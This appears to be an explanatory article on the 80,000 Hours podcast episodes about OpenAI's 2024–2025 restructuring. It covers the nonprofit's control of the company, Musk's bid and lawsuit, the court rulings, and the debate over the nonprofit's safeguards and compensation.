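# The 80,000 Hours emergency podcast episodes on OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–2025

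## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the first plan to end its control

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a charity in 2015 and added a commercial business under the charity's control in 2019. In late 2024 it proposed to end that control. The charity's legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. Critics doubted that the charity could pursue this purpose nearly as well from outside the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce charities' purposes on the public's behalf, reviewed the proposal for about a year before allowing a heavily revised version in October 2025.

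80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on using their careers to tackle pressing global problems, followed the dispute in six episodes of its podcast. The first, no. 209, was a full-length interview in November 2024. The other five were "emergency" episodes, recorded soon after the news. *Elon tries to crash OpenAI's party* covered Elon Musk's bid of February 2025, and *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI*, the shortest at 37 minutes, covered a court order in March. Two date from a single week in May: *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* and *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*. The last, *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, is from November 2025 and lasts almost two hours.

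Rob Wiblin hosted all six episodes. He is not neutral; he told his first guest, Rose Chan Loui, that he puts the chance of human extinction above 10%. Chan Loui, who appeared four times, directs the Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits at UCLA Law and previously practiced nonprofit and tax law for decades. Tyler Whitmer, the guest on the second May episode and the last one, is a former partner at the trial firm Quinn Emanuel who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology in 2024. Nobody from OpenAI took part, so its side of the argument has to come from its own publications.

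### How the nonprofit controlled the business

The charity (here "the nonprofit"; OpenAI renamed it the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025) first tried to fund its work through donations. It raised $137 million in cash, along with computing credits, by its own later account (OpenAI, 2024). In 2019 its leaders estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, which no one expected donors to supply. They set up a limited partnership for employees and early investors and, beneath it, a limited liability company (LLC), in which Microsoft invested. The nonprofit governed both through another entity, the general partner, which it wholly owned, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. For most purposes, the structure can be treated as two bodies, the nonprofit at the top and the business below it.

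Investors and employees held rights to a share of the LLC's profits rather than ordinary stock, as Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* explains. The operating agreement warned them that there might never be any profits and that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI has described that agreement on its website but, as Wiblin and Whitmer complained on the 80,000 Hours podcast, has never published it, so outsiders know the nonprofit's exact rights only secondhand.

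Chan Loui counted five features of this structure that protected the charitable purpose. The nonprofit had complete control of the business. Whitmer later explained that the nonprofit, as manager of the LLC, could stop the business from releasing a model that looked unsafe. The nonprofit's directors owed their fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in someone else's interest) to the charitable purpose and not to any investor. A majority of them had to be independent, which OpenAI defined as holding no equity in the business. Chan Loui thought this definition was much too narrow. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the board and counted as independent, although he had interests in companies that did business with OpenAI.

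OpenAI also limited investors' returns in two ways. A profit cap held early investors to 100 times their investment, and everything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. And once the nonprofit's board decided that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft and the other investors would lose their share of the profits and their rights to the technology. OpenAI defines AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves a lot of room for argument. Chan Loui pointed out that Microsoft had a strong incentive to deny that AGI had arrived, and the nonprofit to announce that it had.

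The structure had already failed once, in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then, under pressure from employees and investors, took him back five days later. Chan Loui did not take the employees' revolt as evidence of Altman's merits, since nearly all of them had a financial interest in the business. By the time she first spoke to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI had replaced most of the board, and seven of its nine members had served for less than a year.

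Two state attorneys general could act to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose. Delaware's attorney general had authority because OpenAI incorporated there. Her office checks whether a charity keeps to the purpose in its certificate of incorporation (its public founding document) and governs itself properly, including whether directors meet their fiduciary duties and whether any valuation is fair. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority because OpenAI operates and holds its assets there. His office polices how charities use their assets and whether they keep their promises to Californians. Both were already asking questions in November 2024. Chan Loui said that OpenAI needed California's approval, though the duty she then described was to give notice. She expected the parties to settle either way. If the matter reached court, she thought the judge would order a higher payment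 to the nonprofit rather than forbid the restructuring.

### The plan of late 2024

Reuters' *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (2024) first reported the outline of the plan. It would turn the business into a benefit corporation outside the nonprofit board's control, leave the nonprofit with a minority stake, remove the profit cap, and give Altman equity for the first time. A week later, OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round at a $157 billion valuation. According to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024), investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not completed the change within two years. Transformer reported that OpenAI would then have to repay the full sum plus 9% interest.

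OpenAI published the plan on 27 December 2024. The business would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit, in this case OpenAI's mission. The PBC would "run and control" operations and issue ordinary shares. The nonprofit would receive some of those shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. OpenAI gave no figure for the stake. The nonprofit would also hire staff to fund "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science".

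A PBC is not a charity, though the name can mislead because in California a "public benefit corporation" is a type of nonprofit. Chan Loui called the Delaware version's public benefit "purely aspirational". She said the form allows a company to earn less than the maximum profit and involves a periodic report on the good it has done. OpenAI read the law more strictly, as requiring the company to weigh the public benefit. On either reading, the mission would have moved from a body that had to put it first to one that could balance it against returns. This change in directors' duties became the centre of the argument in May 2025.

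In its post, OpenAI justified the plan mainly by the cost of computing. The 2019 estimate of $10 billion had proved far too low, and major companies were now putting hundreds of billions into AI. Investors were willing to back OpenAI, but at this scale they wanted conventional equity and "less structural bespokeness". OpenAI also said that the existing structure kept the board from directly considering the interests of the people who paid for the work. It argued that the change would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced charities in history, whereas the old arrangement did not let it "easily do more than control the for-profit".

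OpenAI treated control as a burden that kept the nonprofit from giving money away, whereas the plan's critics valued control itself and saw the grants as a lesser substitute. Whitmer noticed that the description of the nonprofit's future work mentioned neither AI safety nor the benefits of AGI. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, spoke of "red flags" in The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He wanted to know how OpenAI would distribute voting rights, and he feared that a rich, separate nonprofit would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company".

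### Chan Loui's judgement in November 2024

Chan Loui spoke a month before the December post, when she had only press reports to rely on, and she assumed that the nonprofit would at least keep working on AI. But she doubted that any payment could make up for what it would lose. She told 80,000 Hours that the nonprofit, unlike an ordinary foundation, mattered for its place inside a company building the technology rather than for the money it could give out: "It's not a numerical amount. It's a position that is rare." Wiblin supplied much of the argument, saying that foundations in this field struggle to spend even a few billion dollars well and that much of the important work can only happen inside AI companies or governments. He stopped short of saying that the nonprofit should refuse to sell.

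If the nonprofit did sell control, Chan Loui thought the buyers owed it a premium on top of its share of the profits. Buyers of a controlling stake in an ordinary company commonly pay 20% to 40% extra, and she understood that the nonprofit's own lawyers accepted the principle. But Karen Blackistone, general counsel of an investment firm, told Transformer that the law did not oblige a buyer to pay for control separately. Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz held that the nonprofit must receive compensation for everything of value it gives up.

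The form of payment worried Wiblin more than the amount. Shares in a private company are often hard to sell for years, and a nonprofit with billions in stock but no cash could not fund anything while AI was taking shape. Chan Loui compared this to waiting for someone to die so you can collect a bequest. She favoured a mix of cash and stock, with some voting shares so the nonprofit would still have a say. Wiblin suggested giving the nonprofit the right to sell about 10% of its holding each year. OpenAI was short of cash, which made a large upfront payment unlikely, and the December post mentioned only shares.

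She also doubted that the nonprofit could bargain for any of this. By law, such a sale should take place at arm's length, as if between strangers, but the buyer's chief executive sat on the seller's board and stood to receive equity. The nonprofit's directors were part-time, its former employees had moved to the business, and it had reported about $19 million in assets for 2022, while the business was worth $157 billion. It had its own lawyers, but Chan Loui could not tell whether it had its own valuation experts. She and two colleagues had written earlier that year that protecting the charitable interest would be "a heroic task". In the interview she still seemed to think so, though the attorneys general's interest encouraged her.

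She conceded, however, that if investors refused to put in more money unless the nonprofit gave up control, the board could reasonably conclude that doing so was the best way to serve the nonprofit's purpose. The nonprofit had created the business because donations could not pay for its research, and the need for money had grown since. Without new investment, the business would fall behind Google or Anthropic, and the nonprofit would control a company that could no longer do what it was for.

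Wiblin questioned the premise, suggesting that another investor, perhaps SoftBank, might accept a hundredfold cap even if Microsoft would not. He hoped the attorneys general would ask for proof. The record from 2024 partly supports both of them. Investors made the $6.6 billion conditional on the restructuring, so their objection to the old terms was serious. But OpenAI had agreed to that condition before either attorney general had approved anything, so it had accepted by contract part of the financial pressure it could now cite. The December post named no investor who had rejected the old terms.

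### What the nonprofit's share was worth

Judging a price required valuing the nonprofit's claim on profits, which would pay nothing until the business had made an enormous amount of money. Chan Loui calculated that a $10 billion investment with a cap of 100 times would allow Microsoft alone to take $1 trillion before the nonprofit received anything. Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion and was not the only investor. Wiblin had heard lower estimates of the threshold, down to $200 billion.

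The nonprofit receives only OpenAI's total profits above a threshold, measured in today's money. Suppose the threshold is $1 trillion. If OpenAI were certain to make $200 billion, the nonprofit's claim would be worthless. But if OpenAI had, as Wiblin supposes, a 99% chance of making nothing and a 1% chance of making $100 trillion, the claim would be worth 1% of $99 trillion, or about $1 trillion. A very risky company can therefore be worth more to the nonprofit than a safe, moderately successful one, because the nonprofit collects everything above the threshold and bears none of the loss when profits fall short.

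Wiblin meant this as an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on the guesses behind it. If the prize were $10 trillion at the same 1% odds, the claim would be worth $90 billion. The investors of October 2024 cannot have believed figures close to the original ones, since they valued the whole business at less than a sixth of $1 trillion. But they plainly saw some value in the claim. Chan Loui observed that they were fighting to have the cap removed, which they would have had little reason to do if they never expected to reach it.

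The figures in circulation came from cruder methods. According to press reports, OpenAI planned to give the nonprofit a stake of about $37.5 billion, or 24% of the $157 billion valuation. Chan Loui had heard that this low figure reflected the nonprofit's interest in the intellectual property. The high figure, about $80 billion, is half of the valuation. Transformer traced it to a tax filing in which OpenAI reported no "controlled entities", from which Chan Loui inferred that the nonprofit had a right to at most half of future profits. The resulting $78.5 billion was therefore a ceiling on the profit share and included nothing for control. Adding a control premium of 20% to 40% would raise it to between $94 billion and $110 billion. Musk's bid of $97.4 billion in February 2025 provided an outside valuation of the same asset. The nonprofit eventually received 26% of the company, which was by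 then worth much more.

### Whether the nonprofit could change its purpose

A fair price would have settled only part of the legal question, because the December plan also gave the nonprofit new work, and a charity cannot freely move its existing assets to a different cause. Chan Loui explained the rule for 80,000 Hours in February 2025. A charity may change its purpose only if the old one has become illegal, impossible to fulfil, impracticable, or wasteful, meaning that the charity has more assets than the purpose needs. Even then, the new purpose must stay as close as possible to the old one.

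Nobody suggested that trying to make AGI benefit humanity had become illegal or impossible, and OpenAI was too desperate for capital to claim that it had too much. The remaining ground was impracticability, since OpenAI could argue that investors would not fund the work while the nonprofit remained in charge. Chan Loui thought this "a very tough hurdle", because the argument confuses building AGI with ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. Many companies were trying to build AGI, and that did not make them charities.

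Her position here had shifted somewhat from her concession in a November interview, when she read out the nonprofit's original 2015 purpose of providing funding for AI research and development. Under that wording, a shortage of funds does undermine the purpose itself. But in the 2020 certificate, which was the one in force, OpenAI committed the nonprofit "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and listed research as one way of doing so. A charity with that purpose might fulfil it by making less money or by slowing down.

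In 80,000 Hours' *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI*, Chan Loui explained that OpenAI would likely reply that it was not changing the purpose at all. OpenAI saw itself as the responsible developer in a race that included bad actors, so it would argue that winning served humanity and required capital that the nonprofit's control kept away. This is a coherent argument for freeing the business from that control, but it does much less to explain why the nonprofit should then take up health care and education.

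The plan looked weakest on the requirement of closeness to the nonprofit's original purpose. The 2020 certificate allows the nonprofit to fund AI research and support related work in education, economics and safety policy, so a foundation that made grants on AI might have fitted within it, but general grants for health care would not. Many charities include a clause in their certificates allowing any lawful charitable purpose, but OpenAI had left it out. Chan Loui thought a watchdog that monitored and reported on OpenAI and its competitors would come closer to the original purpose, though not nearly as close as a place inside the company.

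She suspected that OpenAI had modelled its plan on the 1990s conversions of nonprofit hospitals and health insurers, such as Blue Cross, into for-profit companies. State attorneys general allowed them on condition that the charitable assets went into new grantmaking foundations, several of which are now among the largest in the United States. A charity can therefore leave its business and become a funder, but those foundations had to keep working on health, and health care grants recognisably continue the work of a hospital. Horwitz, who has studied the conversions, also warned that some of the foundations, though large, should have received far more.

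## Musk's $97.4 billion bid and the March 2025 court order

On 10 February 2025, Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, was one of its largest early donors, and had left its board in 2018. When he made the bid, he ran a competitor, xAI, and was suing OpenAI to stop the restructuring. He said he wanted the nonprofit to return to its original purpose rather than become a general grantmaker. Chan Loui spoke to 80,000 Hours the next day, when she knew little about the bid beyond the price and his stated aim.

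### The board's duty to consider the bid

OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would give up control in return for compensation, and Chan Loui thought this had "opened the market". The directors did not have to accept an unsolicited offer, but they now had to consider other offers and have reasons for turning them down. Because they owed their duty to the charitable purpose, they could weigh a bid's credibility and its effect on that purpose as well as its price. They would also have to persuade the attorneys general that OpenAI's own plan served the purpose better.

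Rejecting the bid on price alone would have been difficult. Musk was offering more than twice the $30–40 billion that the press had reported for OpenAI's plan, and Chan Loui expected his offer to set a minimum price unless the board could show why it was wrong. The bid equalled about 62% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation, but about 37% of the $260 billion valuation at which SoftBank was by then discussing an investment. Chan Loui thought an offer that looked good at the old valuation might be too low at the new one. Neither percentage measures the nonprofit's actual share, since nobody had settled what its claim on profits and its control were worth.

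Chan Loui and Wiblin then examined the reasons the board might give for refusing the bid. One was doubt that Musk had the money. Wiblin said signed commitments from Musk's backers would address this, and Chan Loui expected Musk to ask OpenAI where its own money would come from. Musk had not said whether he would pay in cash.

The board could also cite antitrust law, because the purchase would give Musk control of two leading AI companies. Chan Loui thought this was a real problem. But the new administration, in which Musk had a role, seemed relaxed about mergers, so neither she nor Wiblin would guess how the government would respond.

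A nonprofit has no owner, so nobody can buy it. Chan Loui explained that when one charity rescues another, it usually provides money in exchange for a majority of the board seats, and she imagined Musk asking for the same. The directors could object that his appointees would neglect the mission or pursue it incompetently. Musk could respond by nominating someone like Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, whom the board would struggle to call unqualified.

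Musk's letter to the board gave the board a better argument against the bid. In the letter, which OpenAI filed in court a few days later, a group of buyers offered to acquire "all assets" of the nonprofit. Wiblin had assumed that the board could not call the sale bad for the mission, because the nonprofit would carry on with its purpose intact. But after selling all its assets, the nonprofit would no longer control OpenAI. It would have more money than under the December plan, while a competitor would hold the position that Chan Loui considered priceless.

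Altman responded before the board did, posting "no thank you" on X, Musk's social network, and jokingly offering to buy X for a tenth of Musk's bid. Chan Loui called this a slip because the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board, which was supposed to act at arm's length from the company Altman ran. His later messages mentioned the board, but she wondered whether he had consulted it. She also wondered whether he had consulted it about Stargate, a new data-centre venture that would need hundreds of billions of dollars.

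The board unanimously rejected the bid on 14 February, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale. This did not really answer Chan Loui's point, since OpenAI still planned to compensate the nonprofit for giving up control. But the bid may have changed the plan. By March the Financial Times had reported that the nonprofit might receive outsized voting rights, partly to fend off hostile takeovers. Chan Loui said this "almost sounds like a reversal", depending on how far those rights went.

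### Chan Loui's forecast and conditions

A listener asked Chan Loui how likely the restructuring was to fail. She expected a delay while the attorneys general reviewed the documents, followed by some kind of deal, but she gave no probability. She noted that most observers saw the bid as a tactic to drive up the price. She also warned that an attorney general might overrule the office's own charity lawyers for political or economic reasons, such as keeping OpenAI's jobs in California.

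If a deal did go through, she wanted it to meet three conditions:

- The nonprofit should receive fair market value, partly in liquid form.
- Its board should be free of the company's oversight, and no more than half of the directors should have financial interests in OpenAI or its partners. Otherwise, she said, it would become a typical corporate foundation, which often ends up giving money to causes that its customers favour.
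- Its new work should include the watchdog role she had suggested.

All three assume that the nonprofit would lose control. Encode, a youth-led AI policy group that had filed a brief in Musk's case, rejected that assumption and opposed the restructuring at any price, arguing that the nonprofit's position inside the company mattered more than ever.

### The order of 4 March

Three weeks after the bid, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to pause the restructuring while Musk's case awaited trial. Her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) is dated 4 March. A preliminary injunction is an exceptional remedy, and the plaintiff normally has to show that he is likely to win, that he will suffer irreparable harm without it, that the "balance of equities" (broadly, fairness between the parties) favours him, and that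 it would serve the public interest. The federal appeals court for the region lets strength on one point make up for some weakness on another.

Musk and his fellow plaintiffs asked for four injunctions, and the court readily rejected three. They accused OpenAI of telling investors not to fund its competitors, but relied on newspaper reports and could not produce a statement from any investor. They complained about people who had ties to both OpenAI and Microsoft, but those people had left OpenAI's board before the plaintiffs raised the claim. Because the plaintiffs no longer held any position in the nonprofit, California law did not allow them to sue over self-dealing by directors.

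The remaining request concerned the restructuring itself. Musk argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which would legally bind OpenAI to use them for an agreed purpose. He had emails but no gift agreement. In September 2017 he threatened to stop giving unless OpenAI committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered making it a for-profit. Gonzalez Rogers found the emails "highly suggestive" but called his chance of success a toss-up, which was not enough to grant the request.

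The podcast gave both $41 million and $44 million as the amount Musk had donated to OpenAI, and Fortune (2025) reported that his lawyer put it at about $45 million. Gonzalez Rogers wrote in March 2025 that it was undisputed that the donations exceeded $44 million, but the parties later disagreed about the amount. By January 2026, with more evidence, she put it at about $38 million, of which $12.7 million had paid for OpenAI's offices.

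The judge was much more favourable to Musk on the other parts of the test, provided that a trust existed. In that case, she wrote, the equities "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs", because Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves, and preventing a breach would also serve the public. She agreed that using the public's money to fund a charity's conversion into a business causes irreparable harm, but remarked that Musk's attempt to buy the assets weakened his claim to be suffering it. She offered to try the trust claim in the autumn of 2025, but thought the full case would not be ready until 2027 or 2028.

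### Who can sue over a charity's assets

Most people who object to how a charity uses its money cannot sue because they lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular case. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that those with standing in California are the charity itself or one of its members, its officers and directors, anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and the attorney general. Musk was no longer a director, so she thought he needed something like a contract, and that an ordinary donation would not be enough. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School took the same view in Fortune (2025), comparing a donor without a contract to a parent who cannot choose a grown child's career.

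Chan Loui also described two rare ways for an outsider to represent the public. One is "relator status", which the attorney general can grant to let someone bring the state's case under the state's supervision. In California, she had seen it used mostly in disputes over who was entitled to a public office. Musk had applied, but the attorney general had not replied by the time of the order. Wiblin suspected party politics, since both attorneys general were Democrats, but a simpler objection was that Musk owned a competitor and had just tried to buy the assets he was offering to protect.

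The other route, she said, was for the judge to admit a "special interest" party, such as a foundation concerned with AI safety. The judge would have to find that the attorney general was failing to act, perhaps for lack of money or staff, and that the assets would otherwise go unprotected. The alleged misconduct would have to be serious, and the remedy would have to suit the charity's purpose. Chan Loui thought OpenAI's case could pass this test, even if the attorney general objected. Wiblin saw this as a serious threat to OpenAI, because the company might satisfy the attorneys general and still face a well-funded opponent before a sympathetic judge.

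### Whether the judge was sending a signal

Wiblin and Chan Loui both mistakenly treated Musk's standing as the question that the judge had found evenly balanced. In a footnote, Gonzalez Rogers found his standing sufficient for the purposes of the motion because he was a "settlor", the person whose gift creates a trust. The question she considered a toss-up was whether he had created a trust. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a pseudonymous blogger with no legal training, explained this by going through the order line by line.

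The mistake affects how encouraging the order should look to OpenAI's critics. If Musk had lacked only standing, an attorney general could have taken over a case the judge already seemed to favour. But her favourable remarks depended on promises made to Musk, which might not have created a trust.

Chan Loui partly answered this by arguing that OpenAI's assets were charitable because of its commitments to the public, beginning with its certificate of incorporation, and that Musk's expectations as a donor did not matter. An attorney general could rely on those commitments without proving anything about Musk's emails. That would have been a stronger case than Musk's, but Gonzalez Rogers had not ruled on it.

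Some commentators thought the judge had written the order to prod the attorneys general into acting, which Chan Loui found "a very plausible reading". The forum post offered a more routine explanation, that a judge deciding on an injunction has to discuss the public interest anyway. Delaware's attorney general also had little need of prodding, since she had already told the court that she was reviewing the plan and would demand changes or seek an injunction herself if necessary. In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest took a middle position. He understood the judge to mean that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in the plan, but that she needed more evidence.

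The offer of an early trial is the best evidence for Chan Loui's reading. Gonzalez Rogers could have denied the motion without making that offer, and she justified it by citing the public interest and the harm an unlawful conversion could do. Whatever she intended, OpenAI now had to plan for a possible trial. But even if Musk had won, she would still have had to find a suitable remedy. An order that cut OpenAI off from investment might have ruined the nonprofit's most valuable asset, and Musk, as a competitor, was poorly placed to advise on what would serve the charity instead.

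### The bind facing the nonprofit's directors

If OpenAI defended the plan as the way to win the race to AGI, a court might have to decide whether such a race is good for humanity. Wiblin noted that judges seldom face such questions, and the best method he could think of was to survey experts, most of whom would have a commercial stake in the answer. Chan Loui said the argument required the public to trust that OpenAI was the best company to win. The argument was also hard to reconcile with the Charter, OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first.

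Wiblin thought the order put the directors in a difficult position. If they went ahead with the restructuring and a court later stopped them, they would damage staff morale and fundraising, and they might have to answer for ignoring a warning. Chan Loui was less worried about their personal risk. Someone could certainly sue them for breach of fiduciary duty, but she assumed they had liability insurance, which would protect directors who had studied the information and used ordinary business judgement. They might lose that protection if they had been reckless, but she doubted they had come close to that.

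She was less sure what they ought to do. She thought a seat inside the company was valuable only if the board would overrule management when the two disagreed. She wondered whether, if the board would not, a truly independent and well-funded nonprofit might do more from outside. Wiblin preferred a compromise in which investors received more of the profits while the nonprofit kept the power to make OpenAI slow down or test its models more thoroughly. He was not confident that the directors felt able to use that power against Altman.

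### What became of Musk's lawsuit

The autumn trial did not happen. Gonzalez Rogers split the case into two phases in April 2025, and a jury heard the first a year later, after OpenAI had completed its restructuring. Chan Loui had welcomed the early date because it might avoid the need to unwind a finished deal.

OpenAI continued to contest Musk's standing. In an October 2025 motion, it argued that he had not made the cash donations on which his claim rested, since the money had passed through intermediaries (OpenAI, 2025). Musk had used donor-advised funds (accounts whose donors can recommend grants but no longer own the money) and another charity that collected gifts for OpenAI in its early days.

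Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument in January 2026, in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She reasoned that the intermediaries had passed on the money as Musk advised, and that a contrary rule would leave many charitable trusts without anyone to enforce them. She traced the wider principle that the attorney general is not the only person who can sue to *Holt*, a 1964 California Supreme Court case. A later court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over a professorship that the university had failed to fill properly. She concluded that Musk had standing both as a settlor and under the "special interest" doctrine, which Chan Loui had seen as a way to replace him.

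By then Musk also had better evidence. In private notes from November 2017, soon after he and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, and that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". Gonzalez Rogers left for trial the questions of whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts and when he had discovered the alleged deception.

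The statute of limitations decided the case. Musk had sued in August 2024, and the law gave him three years from the time he knew, or should have known, of the wrong. He had testified that in 2017 he began to suspect he was being "swindled." Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019, and in 2020 Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Musk replied that the change had been gradual and that he had grasped its extent only in 2023. He said OpenAI had obscured how much of its staff and technology had left the nonprofit, and how high the profit cap was. OpenAI testified that the cap exceeded $250 billion.

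On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, and the judge accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the finding covered both claims against OpenAI, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped it do so.

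Chan Loui was right that Musk was a weak plaintiff, but he lost because of a deadline that neither episode mentioned, not because he lacked standing. He had already overcome the objection to his standing when she discussed it on the podcast.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date on which he should have known was a question of fact. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's answer that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

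## The May 2025 announcement that the nonprofit would keep control

On 5 May 2025, two months after the court order, OpenAI dropped the central part of its December plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business (OpenAI, 2025). The post consisted of a summary by Bret Taylor and a letter from Altman to employees.

Most of the December plan stayed the same. The business would still become a PBC, with the same stated mission as the nonprofit controlling it. Investors and employees would hold ordinary stock, ending the profit cap. The nonprofit would become a "big shareholder", with a stake of unstated size, and would fund much the same charitable work as previously planned.

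Altman again justified the changes mainly by cost, which he now thought might eventually reach trillions of dollars. He also said that PBCs had become the standard form for AGI companies such as Anthropic and xAI. He argued that the profit cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many. Wiblin found this explanation odd because investors were still pressing hard to remove the cap.

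Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers sent California's attorney general a fuller account of what "control" would mean, in response to a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), which the publication Obsolete obtained, says the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. Significant decisions, including any sale of the company or change to its mission, would also need the nonprofit's consent.

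### Why OpenAI changed course

OpenAI credited "civic leaders" and discussions with the two attorneys general for the decision. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, later described a more active role, saying in an October statement that the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta (reproduced in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*). Altman reportedly told journalists that Musk's lawsuit had nothing to do with it, which Fortune (2025) plainly did not believe. The March order had raised the prospect of an early trial, but OpenAI never acknowledged it as a reason. In April, Bonta's office had turned down Musk's request to sue on the state's behalf.

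Chan Loui returned to the podcast on 6 May, most surprised by how quickly the announcement had come. She and Wiblin could only guess at the cause. Wiblin pointed out that the old plan would have ended the attorneys general's oversight of the company, which gave them a reason to resist it. He also wondered whether the nonprofit's directors had only recently looked closely at the plan. Chan Loui thought published criticism had probably forced the board to ask the executives harder questions.

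Much of that criticism came from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that wrote to both attorneys general on 17 April. Whitmer drafted the letter with Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, and with Sunny Gandhi and Nathan Calvin of Encode. The signatories included three Nobel laureates (Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz), the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Margaret Mitchell, ten former OpenAI employees, and Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who wrote a book on PBCs.

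Not For Private Gain (2025) relied heavily on what OpenAI's leaders had said before. Altman told Congress in 2023 that the company's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused" on its mission. In 2019 Brockman explained that OpenAI had not simply become a PBC because it needed to write its own rules, including a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit. The letter asked the attorneys general to find out what had changed. It also argued that no price could compensate for the nonprofit's loss of control, and compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

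The coalition had also pointed out that OpenAI had not explained why the simpler capital structure investors wanted required ending the nonprofit's control. In May, OpenAI came close to conceding the point by proposing to simplify its shares while keeping the nonprofit in control. Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. OpenAI's lawyers still maintained that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of the existing structure, but they named none of them and blamed the lack of conventional equity, not the nonprofit's control.

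### The six safeguards

In the April letter, the coalition listed six existing OpenAI safeguards that the restructuring put at risk. Five people, including Whitmer and Dorff, updated the list in a second letter in May. Because OpenAI had published so few details, they assessed what Delaware law would provide "by default" if OpenAI made no special commitments.

| Safeguard in the existing structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
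|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | No | No by default |
| Leaders have a duty to the purpose that the attorneys general can enforce | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits are capped, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Rumoured no | No |
| A majority of the board is independent | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to AGI, and assist it | Unknown | Unknown |

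By this count, the announcement had not definitely saved any of the six. However, Not For Private Gain (2025) took a milder tone in its May letter than the title of Whitmer's podcast episode, *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*. The signatories called the new plan a possible "step in the right direction" and were encouraged that the board had listened.

### Chan Loui's reasons for optimism

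Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that there was "something to celebrate". The December plan would have reduced the nonprofit to a typical corporate foundation, and OpenAI had now recommitted the nonprofit to its original purpose. But she noticed that OpenAI had promised it a "large" shareholding and avoided the words "largest" and "majority". She took this to mean that the nonprofit would own less than half.

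Chan Loui did not think this had to weaken the nonprofit's control, because a company can separate control from ownership. It can issue a class of shares with extra votes, so that a minority owner can elect the board. Or it can sign a contract that lets the nonprofit veto certain decisions regardless of how many shares it holds. She saw an advantage in the contract because the nonprofit might want to sell shares to raise money without giving up its powers.

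Wiblin suggested that the veto could exempt ordinary products and cover only the most powerful new systems, which the nonprofit might want to delay while it studied the risks. Chan Loui thought investors should accept this. She said that if they and OpenAI refused, it would mean they did not intend to develop AI in the way they claimed.

She was also willing to give up the profit cap, since the nonprofit had received no distributions so far and an ordinary shareholding might serve it better. But she considered this a fair trade only if the nonprofit got control over safety in return, including the ability to slow the company down.

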